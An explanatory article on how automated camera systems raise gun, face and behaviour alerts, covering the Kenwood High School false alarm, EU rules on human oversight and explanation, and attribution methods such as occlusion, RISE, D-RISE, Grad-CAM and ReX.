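# Explaining automated camera alerts to law enforcement operators

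## How a camera system raises an alert

Police forces, schools and private monitoring centres use software that examines camera footage and sends an alert when the footage appears to show something of interest, such as a gun, a wanted face or a fight. The operator who receives the alert must dismiss it, pass it on or act on it, sometimes within a minute or two. The software uses a classifier, a program that gives an image a score between 0 and 1 for a label such as "handgun". If the score passes a preset threshold, the system sends the alert.

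An alert usually includes a picture, a place and a time, and sometimes a percentage score. An explanation would add something about why the system produced that score. Researchers have devised many ways to generate explanations, but these may not describe the system accurately or help an operator who has a minute to decide. Their accuracy and usefulness both depend on what happens between the camera and the operator's screen.

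### From pixels to a message

In an invented example, a school camera films a student holding a bag of crisps. A gun detector gives the bag a score of 0.87 for "handgun". The score is above the school's threshold of 0.80, so the system sends an alert. This is a false alarm, meaning an alert for something that was not there.

The frame reaches the detector as a grid of numbers. A high-definition frame has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, which makes about 6.2 million numbers. The detector is a neural network that passes these numbers through a series of stages, called layers. Each layer has many small detectors, called units. A unit in the first layer takes in a patch only a few pixels wide, multiplies each value by a parameter fixed in training, and adds up the results. It outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

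Suppose one unit covers a patch of three pixels by three, with parameters of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On an evenly grey patch, the weighted sum is 0. On a patch with a brightness of 20 on the left and 200 on the right, it is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. The unit therefore responds to vertical edges that go from dark on the left to light on the right. Nobody has to design such units, because they tend to emerge in the first layer during training, when software compares the network's scores with the correct labels for many pictures and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors.

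Units in the next layer take the first layer's outputs as inputs, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as a corner, a curve or a stretch of texture. In later layers, some units respond to parts of objects, like a short tube or fingers closed round something. People call these patterns "barrel" and "grip", but a unit that responds strongly to gun barrels may also respond to the folded edge of a crisp packet.

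The last layer adds up the evidence for "handgun" into a single number, z, and a standard formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For the invented bag, z is 1.90, which gives a score of 0.87. The threshold score of 0.80 corresponds to a z of about 1.39, so the bag's z exceeded the threshold by about 0.5. A score of 0.87 does not by itself mean there is an 87 per cent chance that the object is a gun.

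In commercial gun detection, a person usually checks the image before the police receive an alert. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes software that labels each object in the frame (a dog, a human, a possible gun) and sends pictures of guns to a remote operations centre, where staff validate them before alerts go to local police. The process supposedly takes less than five seconds, which leaves very little time for anyone to read an explanation.

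### What moving the threshold does

Say that the invented detector meets six objects in a week. Two are handguns, with scores of 0.93 and 0.74. The others are the bag of crisps (0.87), an umbrella (0.82), a phone (0.71) and a stapler (0.55). Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Alerts | Guns found | Guns missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
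| 0.80 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the system sends no alert about the student with the crisps, but it also misses any gun that scores 0.89. At 0.70, it detects both guns but sends the operator one more innocent person's picture. Only a detector that better separates guns from other objects could improve both columns at once. A real school has far more harmless objects than guns, so lowering the threshold there increases the last column much faster than it does here.

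Omnilert, a Virginia company whose gun detector runs in more than 600 schools, prefers false alarms to missed guns. In a statement that appeared in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, it wrote that its system sends "anything that could be a firearm" to trained people because a missed gun is the worst outcome. A low detection threshold doesn't help, however, if no camera films the gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old in the cafeteria while Omnilert's system was running. The system produced no score or alert, and the company told Undark that the student had not brandished the weapon in view of a camera with gun detection.

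### An object, a face, a behaviour

A gun alert is the easiest to explain because it concerns an object. The system can draw a box around the object, and the operator can look inside the box and disagree. The explanation still has to show which parts of the picture raised the score, such as a bag, the fingers around it, and perhaps the angle of the arm.

A face recognition network compares the face on camera with every photograph on a watchlist, which holds the faces of people the police are looking for. It turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close the camera face's list is to each of the others. The resulting score measures similarity, and the system raises an alert when the score reaches a set threshold. The camera frame alone cannot explain an alert, because the same face would raise none against a watchlist with no similar photograph. An explanation has to show which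 regions of the two faces matched and how much higher this match scored than the next best one.

Unusual behaviour is harder to detect. PACA, a crowd-monitoring system from the University of Agder in Norway, is a research project that its developers do not intend for real-world use. *AI4Citizens*, a January 2026 analysis from UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, describes how it works. One program covers each human figure in the footage with a solid silhouette and masks device screens, but leaves bags, umbrellas and weapons visible. The masked video then goes to a second program, the anomaly detector. The developers trained this detector on two public collections of footage, with incidents ranging from shoplifting and assault to arson and road accidents, so that it would learn the usual patterns of interaction between people and between people and objects. It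 raises an alert when something departs from those patterns.

The operator then sees the footage with a region highlighted, along with the place, time and duration of the event and a confidence figure from 0 to 100 per cent. The alert does not name a crime, because UNICRI considers such a label contrary to the presumption of innocence. That seems right, but it means the operator is not told what made the event unusual. This is hardly a problem if the footage shows a fight, but if it shows a man standing still, the operator can only guess. What counts as an anomaly also differs between cultures, as UNICRI notes, so the operator may see the behaviour that triggered the alert and still not know whether it matters.

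If a silhouette masks a person's face, skin and clothes, these cannot have caused the alert, and nobody needs an explanation to rule them out. But the masking program misses some people, and a silhouette can still reveal a person's gait or wheelchair.

PACA's developers lowered the threshold so that authorities would miss fewer incidents, accepting more false alarms as a result. UNICRI says false alarms can harm privacy, freedom of assembly and the presumption of innocence. It relies on operators to catch them, but warns that people tend to defer to automated results (automation bias).

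### Kenwood High School, October 2025

The best-documented false alarm of this sort happened in Baltimore County, Maryland. It is a real case, separate from the invented example it closely resembles. The county's school district introduced Omnilert in 2023. Under the procedure described in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety department validate or cancel each alert, and only they notify the police. Principals and other staff receive the same messages "for awareness purposes".

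On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at an image of him and judged that it "closely resembled a gun being held", a company spokesman said in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The team forwarded the image to the district with a short video and the camera's location.

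The rest of the timeline comes from the district:

- 7.04 pm: the alert reaches the district for review.
- 7.05 to 7.06 pm: two district safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it.
- 7.17 pm: the principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
- 7.23 pm: the first officer arrives, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

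Police drew their guns, and body-camera footage shows them handcuffing and searching the students. They found no weapon. (One later account, CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, places the cancellation after the search. The district's timeline contradicts it, and so does the students' own complaint.)

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education delivered its findings in November 2025, and The Baltimore Banner reported them at length. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal had opened it on a phone, followed the link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The investigators noted that zooming in on the student's hand could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. She told them she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. The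 district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it produced no attendance logs, so the investigators could not verify this. The investigators recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, holding training twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds the finding that the district loses control over alert notifications once law enforcement is involved.

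The inspector general also found no bias against students of colour, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender and focuses on a moving object. Allen is Black, and his grandfather remains unconvinced. The inspector general's reasoning describes the software's input, whereas a test for bias would compare false-alarm rates between groups of students. Neither outlet's account of the findings mentions such a comparison.

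The four students sued on 17 November 2026, and no court has yet tested their allegations. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026), they claim that the alert carried a 90 per cent confidence rating, that the three reviewers recognised a bag of crisps, and that more than ten minutes later the principal opened the original alert, took a screenshot and sent it to the resource officer. Their lawyer calls this overriding the cancellation. WMAR-2 News reported that the students also claim the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. The defendants include the school board, the police department and Omnilert. The students want damages and a bar on the system until the district improves its training and protocols. Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and replied that "a canceled alert must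 stay canceled". The district and the police declined to comment.

WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the students cite the inspector general for the claim that more than 99 per cent of the district's alerts were false positives. The Baltimore Banner reported instead that the inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of alerts required a call to the police. These claims are not equivalent, because a toy gun or a police officer's holstered pistol could set off an alert that needs no call, without the detector making an error like mistaking a bag of chips for a gun.

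### Where an explanation could have helped

Nobody has publicly established what triggered the Kenwood alert. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general concluded that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat" and had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. The district maintains that all alerts concern objects, not individuals. These accounts differ, and the press reports describe no measurement of the network that would show which is right.

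Such a measurement might have mattered at Omnilert's monitoring desk, where a reviewer looked at the picture and passed it on. If the reviewer had seen that the score depended on the angle of the hand and hardly at all on the object in it, they would have had reason to look again. The explanation might also have drawn the reviewer's attention to the very pose that made the object look like a gun.

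This kind of review also failed in Florida. In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo went into lockdown after a ZeroEyes detector mistook a student's clarinet for a firearm. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company's analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before anyone notifies the school or the police.

The three people who cancelled the Kenwood alert needed no explanation beyond the image, which they judged correctly in about two minutes. The principal did not know that they had cancelled it. A heat map, which shows the picture with the parts that counted most in the strongest colour, would have given her another image to enlarge on a small screen, but not that information. If the alert did include the 90 per cent figure, it described the network's output and did not reflect the reviewers' later disagreement.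 The most useful explanation for the officers on their way to the school would have been a plain sentence saying that software had flagged the image and reviewers had cancelled the alert.

### One output, or the whole system

An explanation of why a particular frame scored 0.87 applies only to that frame, and researchers call it a local explanation. A global explanation covers the whole system, including which shapes the detector generally responds to, which harmless objects it tends to confuse with guns, and how well it works in poor light. An operator with an alert on the screen mostly needs a local explanation, while someone choosing a threshold or auditing a year of alerts also needs a global one. At Kenwood, the inspector general's remark about the angle of the hand was local and the remark about race was global, so each needs its own evidence.

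An alert could report four things about the classifier behind it. For the invented bag of crisps they might look like this:

- Key inputs: the parts of the frame that drove the score, say the folded top of the bag and two fingers.
- Weights: how much each of those parts counted, with the fold, for instance, counting twice as much as the fingers. These weights belong to the explanation and are distinct from the network's learned parameters.
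- Confidence: how sure the system was, and how far that figure deserves belief.
- Learned features: what the network's units respond to across all pictures, such as any dark angular shape in a closed hand.

The learned features are a property of the whole system, while the other three can describe a single alert. PACA's screen shows a confidence figure and a highlighted region, but UNICRI does not specify whether the region marks where the event took place or what raised the score. These can be different parts of the image. For example, a box around the bag of crisps shows where the detector places the gun, but the pixels that pushed the score past 0.80 may lie outside the box, in the student's wrist or sleeve.

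## What the operator must be able to do with an explanation

An explanation on an operator's screen has to help the operator make an immediate decision. In the invented alert for the bag of crisps, the operator first has to interpret the output correctly and not read the score of 0.87 as a probability. If the picture shows a bag, the operator has to be able to overrule the system by cancelling the alert. Weeks later, a parent or a lawyer may ask why the operator cancelled the alert or passed it on, and the operator has to be able to give a better reason than that the system sent it.

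The operator has perhaps a minute and needs to know how far to trust the score. The student in the picture needs a different explanation after the event, mostly about who looked at the image, what they made of it, and why someone called the police. It can run to several pages, but it must make sense to someone who has never seen the software. European Union law has separate provisions for the operator and the student, although neither covers every kind of camera alert.

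### What EU law gives the operator and the student

The EU's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these duties fall on providers, who develop the systems, and others on deployers, such as police forces, who use them. Article 14, on human oversight, is the provision that concerns the operator. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

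Article 14(4)(c), on correctly interpreting the output, comes closest to requiring an explanation. It mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what to take into account. A heat map would be such a tool, but a provider could argue that a sharp picture and good training are enough. Overriding the output, covered by Article 14(4)(d), depends on procedure as much as on software, as the cancelled alert at Kenwood High School showed.

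Three other articles support this one. In the Act's 2024 text, Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover, where applicable, how the system explains its output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and normally to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Article 12 requires the system to produce those logs. Its most specific requirements are for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. For these systems, the log must record when the system ran, which database it used, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The log does not have to include an explanation, so an auditor could learn who confirmed a match but not why the system proposed it.

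For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) of the Act also bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national legislators can exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate, so the bodies most likely to run a watchlist may not have to follow it. Even where the rule applies, two people who look at the same misleading heat map may make the same mistake.

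It is also hard to tell whether this oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open challenge to define when oversight is "effective", or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough.

The student's provision is Article 86. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law may restrict the right. Because the deployer has to answer, a police force would have to explain what it did with an alert, and it could explain little if its operator had recorded no reasons.

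### Which camera alerts are high-risk

A gun detector that identifies nobody is apparently not a high-risk system. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, with biometrics under point 1 and law enforcement under point 6. According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page, point 6 does not cover the detection of objects, including weapons. Point 1 does not apply either, because a detector that looks only for guns does not compare faces. Annex III also covers education, but for admissions, assessment and cheating in tests. On this reading, if police in an EU country handcuffed the student with the crisps after an alert, neither Article 14 nor Article 86 would apply to that alert.

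That result is strange for an alert that can lead to drawn guns, but it follows from how the Act classifies systems. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, the key criterion is generally the provider's stated purpose for the system, and the stated purpose of a gun detector is to find guns.

It is less clear whether behaviour alerts are covered. The European Commission leaves out systems that detect unusual movements, such as running, a fighting stance or a posture that could mean someone is holding a weapon, if they don't identify anyone. But its *Biometrics* page treats a police body camera that flags "aggressive posture" as high-risk emotion recognition, because it infers anger from a person's gait, posture and face. Whether a system detects a fighting stance or an aggressive posture may depend on how the provider describes it. A system like PACA,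 which flags departures from usual patterns and names no emotion, would probably be left out too.

Most face alerts come from high-risk systems. Comparing faces from a stadium's wall cameras with a database after an incident, for example, is high-risk. In the Commission's view, using a camera at the stadium entrance to check arrivals against a list of banned people is not high-risk, because visitors step up to the camera to get in, so the identification is not remote. Someone who looks like a banned visitor would therefore have the protection of the two-person check in the stands but not at the entrance.

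None of these examples is binding. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation on 19 May 2026, and Mondaq expects market surveillance authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force either. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the uses in Annex III. FEDIL's *AI Act update* adds a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use. It is less clear whether the delay applies to Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, because Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. The student's right could therefore start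 earlier than the operator's, although it depends on a classification in the delayed part.

### Rules that do not depend on the AI Act

The Law Enforcement Directive (2016) governs how police in the EU handle personal data and does not use the AI Act's risk classes. Article 11 prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A law may authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. A recital, which is not legally binding, adds a right to an explanation of the decision.

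If an operator properly checks an alert, the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing and the prohibition does not apply. It is less clear whether it applies when an operator approves everything in a few seconds. *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, October 2025) cites the EU Court of Justice's ruling in C-634/21 and concludes that the law treats an AI suggestion as an automated decision when human input is minimal. That ruling concerned credit scoring under the EU's general data protection law, so applying it to police alerts requires a further inference.

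In Britain, the College of Policing's guidance on live facial recognition leaves the decision to stop someone with an officer, who must assess the alert first. The Metropolitan Police call this step adjudication and tell officers to consider the person, the system and the surroundings. Officers therefore need to do more than compare two photographs; they have to know, for instance, how poor light affects the software. In 2020, however, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, partly because the force had never made sure that its software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The force had people review each match, but this did not excuse the failure.

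No general US federal statute entitles an operator to an explanation. Some states regulate face recognition. Washington's 2020 law, for example, requires meaningful human review of decisions with legal effects, by trained people who have the authority to change them. It also forbids police to treat a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. The law does not regulate gun detectors that don't recognise faces.

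### The passenger data judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its fullest reasoning on why a reviewer needs reasons in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The case concerned a directive under which police units compare air passengers' booking records with databases and "pre-determined criteria". Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the European Commission's description of these criteria as a filter for passengers who fit certain abstract profiles, intended to find suspects whom the authorities do not yet know. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged the scheme.

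The first of the three premises in the Court's argument is that a person must individually review every match before the authorities act on it. The directive requires this, and it is necessary because at least five out of six people flagged by the automated processing in 2018 and 2019 proved to be false matches on review.

The second premise is that the reviewer needs to know why there was a match. The Court required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for checking whether the passenger may really be involved in serious crime and whether the processing discriminates. Haitsma finds in *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* that the Court addressed discrimination risks in both the manual review and the automated processing.

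The third premise is that an opaque self-learning system may be unable to supply that reason. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the Court's warning that, because AI is opaque, it could be impossible to work out why a program had flagged a particular passenger. Individual review would then be pointless, and passengers could lose their right to an effective remedy in court. The Court concluded that the directive rules out machine learning that changes its own criteria, or their weighting, without human intervention or review. It relied first on the plain meaning of "pre-determined" and added opacity as a further reason.

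Even if the judgment extended to cameras, its ban would not cover a typical gun detector. The detector's parameters stay fixed between updates, so its criteria do not change during use. The concern about opacity still applies fully, since a network with fixed parameters is no easier to interpret than one that keeps learning.

The second premise is weaker for cameras than for passenger records. A reviewer with a booking record sees a name, a route and a method of payment, none of which looks like terrorism. Without the reason for the match, the reviewer does not know what to check. An operator reviewing a gun alert can look at the picture and see that the object is, for example, a bag of crisps. The three reviewers at Kenwood cancelled the alert without being told how the network had produced it.

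Face alerts fall in between. The operator can compare two photographs, but the software chose the pair because they look alike, so a false match will usually look plausible. The premise holds almost as well for unusual behaviour as it does for passengers, because the footage may not show what triggered the alert.

For all three kinds of alert, the operator also cannot complete one of the Court's two checks from the picture alone, because a single image cannot show whether the system discriminates.

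### What makes an explanation good

Two groups of researchers at public bodies have tried to define a good explanation. For the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles, which do not bind anyone. Applied to the invented alert, they come out as follows:

- Explanation: the system supplies some evidence or reason for its output. This sets no standard of quality, so even a poor reason for the crisps alert would count.
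- Meaningful: the intended recipient understands the explanation. A list of active units might help an engineer, but it would fail an operator.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output. This is separate from whether the output was right. "The fold of the bag and two fingers raised the score" could be an accurate explanation of a false alarm.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough. If the frame is too dark, it should report that instead of a score.

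The last principle would not have stopped the crisps alert. The detector gave the bag a confidence score of 0.87, well above its threshold, and a high score on a wrong detection gives no sign that the system has reached its limits.

Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third principles can conflict. A detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to most readers, and shortening it to make it clear may leave it incomplete. Their example is the American weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which omits the reason for the warning so that many people can understand it and act quickly. They accept the brevity in this case, but note that a little more information may help with people who have stopped heeding warnings.

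The operator is supposed to question a gun alert, and has little time to do it, so an explanation can leave out details but should not be false. Suppose much of an alert's score came from a student's sleeve. "The system saw a gun in the student's hand" would be easy to understand but false, and it would hide the one detail that gives the operator grounds for doubt. A list of 40 image regions with their weights might be accurate, but nobody could use it in a minute. "The sleeve raised the score more than the object did" leaves out a great deal, but it is true and includes the detail the operator needs.

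Zocholl and colleagues work at the Innovation Lab of Europol, the EU's police agency, but write in their own names. They give eleven criteria for a good explanation: it should be simple, contrastive, selective, explicit, deterministic, social, meaningful, accurate, causal, timely and actionable. A "contrastive" explanation compares the case with one that had a different result, such as a similar bag that scored 0.40. A "deterministic" explanation comes out the same each time, and a "social" one suits the recipient's expertise and language.

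Several of the criteria conflict. A selective explanation includes only what a particular question requires, while an explicit one includes all relevant information. The article's practical advice favours brevity: natural language where possible, few words and numbers, and only one numerical measure. An alert showing both a confidence figure and a set of weights would break the last rule. Zocholl and colleagues also suggest giving people separate partial explanations to piece together, so that they keep thinking critically. This may suit an investigator who has an afternoon available, but it is a poor fit for an alert that needs an answer within a minute or two.

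They also observe that neither the AI Act nor the Law Enforcement Directive sets specific technical requirements. A police force buying a system therefore cannot look up which method of explanation to demand or how accurate it has to be, and would have to write those terms into the contract.

### Who benefits when the system is right or wrong

Zocholl and colleagues also consider when an explanation is worth having. They imagine a face recognition system that prompts police to stop people and check their identity, and they rate the benefit to the person affected:

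| Person | System is right | System is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not wanted | No identity check, no benefit | Identity check, high benefit |
| Wanted | Identity check, low benefit | No identity check, no benefit |

Unlike a fugitive, an innocent person does not know why the police stopped them. Zocholl and colleagues infer from this that more accurate systems reduce the need for explanations.

The operator sees only the two cases that lead to an identity check, a fugitive or an innocent person, and cannot yet tell which one it is. An explanation is useful at that point if it helps the operator tell them apart, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does. Greater accuracy may not remove the need for explanations, because even a good detector can send mostly false alarms when guns or wanted people are rare.

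The table also assigns no value to explaining a miss, since a fugitive whom the system misses will not ask for an explanation. If a gun detector missed a weapon, other people would ask for one. After the shooting at Antioch High School, students and their families had good reason to ask why the system had sent no alert.

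## Key inputs and their weights

An engineer can find out which parts of the crisps picture produced the score of 0.87 by hiding parts of it and running the detector again, or by tracing the calculation backwards from the score to the pixels. Hiding parts is slow but works on any detector, including one whose maker keeps the network secret. Tracing is much faster but requires access to the network. Both methods produce an attribution, which gives each part of the picture a weight.

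### Covering one part at a time

The simplest method is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most likely label. The label stayed the same at most other positions, so the face was the key input.

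In a picture of a car, the most active units in a late layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the score depended most on the wheel. Someone who looked only at the most active units would have wrongly concluded that the lettering mattered most.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) moved a 64-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels over pictures 224 pixels wide and high. The classifier runs once for each position of the square, which comes to 441 runs per picture. The method needs only the system's score for each altered picture.

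Occlusion can miss a key input when either of two parts of a picture is enough on its own to produce the label. Suppose a classifier scores a whole frame in which two students each hold an object that looks like a gun. Covering one object leaves the other visible, so the score stays high and occlusion would give both objects a weight near zero.

### Random masks

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) gets round this by hiding many parts at once. It makes thousands of copies of the picture, hides a random half of each, and runs the classifier on all of them. A pixel's importance is roughly the average score of the copies that left it visible:

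importance of a pixel = 1 / (p × N) × Σ (score of copy i) × (mask i at that pixel)

Here N is the number of copies, p is the average share of the picture left visible, and the mask is 1 where a pixel is visible and 0 where it is hidden. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 copies for one network and 8,000 for another. They drew each mask on a seven-by-seven grid, then enlarged it with soft edges and shifted it at random. Masking every pixel independently would have required far more copies, and scattered dots can change a network's score for reasons unrelated to what the picture shows. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, says the soft masks produce smooth heat maps that agree better with human explanations, although that agreement does not prove that the maps are right about the network.

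In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a network wrongly detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the heat map traced the error to the one black sheep. They suspect that the training pictures included few black sheep. An auditor would want this kind of information about a detector that mistakes crisps for guns.

### From a label to a box

A gun detector is harder to explain than a classifier that gives the whole picture one score, because it proposes many boxes. Each box has a position, a score for containing any object (objectness) and a score for each label. When a mask hides part of the frame, the boxes move, and the software has to match the original box to a new one.

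D-RISE, from Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, does this by multiplying three numbers for each new box:

- Overlap: the area the new box shares with the original, divided by the total area the two cover.
- Label similarity: how closely the two boxes' label scores match.
- Objectness: the new box's own score for containing an object.

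If one masked copy of the crisps frame produces a box with an overlap of 0.8, a label similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7, the product is 0.50. If another mask hides the bag and the best remaining box has an overlap of only 0.1, with the other two values unchanged, the product falls to 0.06. D-RISE uses the highest product from each copy where RISE would use the score.

The saliency maps confirmed that detectors use evidence from outside the bounding box. In the published examples, ski poles helped a detector find skis, and a tap helped it find a sink.

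D-RISE can also explain a miss, because someone can draw the target box by hand. In the invented example where a handgun scored 0.74 and raised no alert, an auditor could draw a box around the gun and see which image regions supported the detection and which added little.

With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per picture for one common detector, YOLOv3, and 170 seconds for another, Faster R-CNN, which is too slow for an operator who has a minute to decide. Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024), in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, reduced this time by transforming existing heat maps instead of running the detector many more times. They report explanations similar in quality to those from the best existing tools, produced about a hundred times faster. They tested on driving footage, where the camera moves with the car, and results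 may differ on surveillance footage.

### Tracing the score back through the layers

A gradient measures how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Training software uses the same calculation, called backpropagation, to adjust the network's parameters. For an explanation, the parameters stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these gradients into a heat map. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute gradient among the three colours, which needs only one backward pass through the network. They then drew boxes from the maps and entered a competition for locating objects. Their network was trained only on labels, without boxes. The correct box was missing from their five guesses in 46.4 per cent of pictures, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner.

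A gradient describes how the score would respond to a small change in an input, which can differ greatly from how much that input contributed to the score. For example, the score for "handgun" might rise as a patch of the picture gets darker, then level off once the patch is dark enough. If the patch is already black, making it slightly lighter doesn't change the score, so its gradient is zero, even though there would have been no alert without the dark patch.

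The maps can also fail to separate one label from another. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that methods that trace gradients back to the pixels produced nearly identical "cat" and "dog" maps for a picture containing both animals. An operator who saw such a map for "handgun" could not tell whether the coloured pixels supported "handgun" or some other label.

### Grad-CAM

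Grad-CAM stops at the network's last convolutional layer, where units respond to complex patterns but still correspond to places in the picture. In this layer, copies of the same unit cover the picture in a grid, and each grid of outputs is called a feature map. The method has two steps:

a_k = average over the grid of ∂y / ∂A_k

heat map = max(0, Σ a_k × A_k)

A_k is the feature map of the k-th kind of unit, and y is the label's score before the final formula converts it to a value between 0 and 1. So a_k is the average effect of that kind of unit on the label's score. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its a_k, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero.

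An invented example network has only two kinds of unit and a two-by-two grid. The first kind responds to short tubes and has an a_k of 0.5. The second responds to crinkled foil and has an a_k of −0.2, so it counts against "handgun".

| Position | Tube output | Foil output | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
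| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The heat map leaves the foil at the top left blank because it was evidence against a gun. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other objects, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. But an operator deciding whether to cancel an alert would most want to see the foil.

The maps are also coarse. On two of the networks tested, the grid was 14 by 14. On a high-definition frame, each cell would cover about 137 by 77 pixels, which could include the bag, the hand and part of the sleeve. But Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one normal run of the network and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps were very similar to those from occlusion and took a tiny fraction of the computation.

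### Pixels that suffice on their own

A heat map ranks the pixels but does not say how many of them the network needed. ReX, a tool from Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, looks for a set of pixels that produces the original label when everything else is masked. In the exact definition, the set must be minimal: take anything away and the rest no longer suffices. Finding such a set exactly is computationally intractable, so ReX approximates it:

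1. It divides the picture at random into four rectangles and tests which combinations keep the label.
2. It divides the rectangles that matter into four again, and continues until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all count equally.
3. It repeats this from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results to rank every pixel.
4. It starts with a fully masked picture and restores pixels in order of rank until the label returns.

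In a picture of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone was enough to produce the label "bus". The front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one. A picture of a starfish contained four separate sets of pixels, each enough to produce the label "starfish". An alert can likewise have several correct explanations, and an operator who sees only one may wrongly think that the part of the image it shows was necessary for the alert.

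Chockler and colleagues ranked pixels with several methods and measured how much of the picture they had to restore, following each ranking, before the network gave its original label again. On ResNet50, a standard network, with ImageNet pictures, ReX needed 3.3 per cent of the picture on average, Grad-CAM 4.9 per cent and RISE 10.3 per cent. ReX was designed to make this number small, so its lead isn't surprising. The gap was much wider on a vision transformer, a different type of network, where ReX needed 16.9 per cent and Grad-CAM 62.8 per cent. A police force therefore cannot assume that a method that worked on one version of its detector will work on the next.

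### When the key input is a moment

A fight, or a hand drawing a weapon from a coat, takes place over many frames. An engineer can find the moment that affected the score by hiding a few frames at a time and seeing when the score drops. To find the place as well, the mask has to follow the movement, since a moving hand soon leaves a fixed square. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) extends occlusion in this way, with masks that cover both space and time and can handle several moving objects. Searching both multiplies the computation, so with 441 positions and ten time slots, the classifier would have to process 4,410 versions of the same clip.

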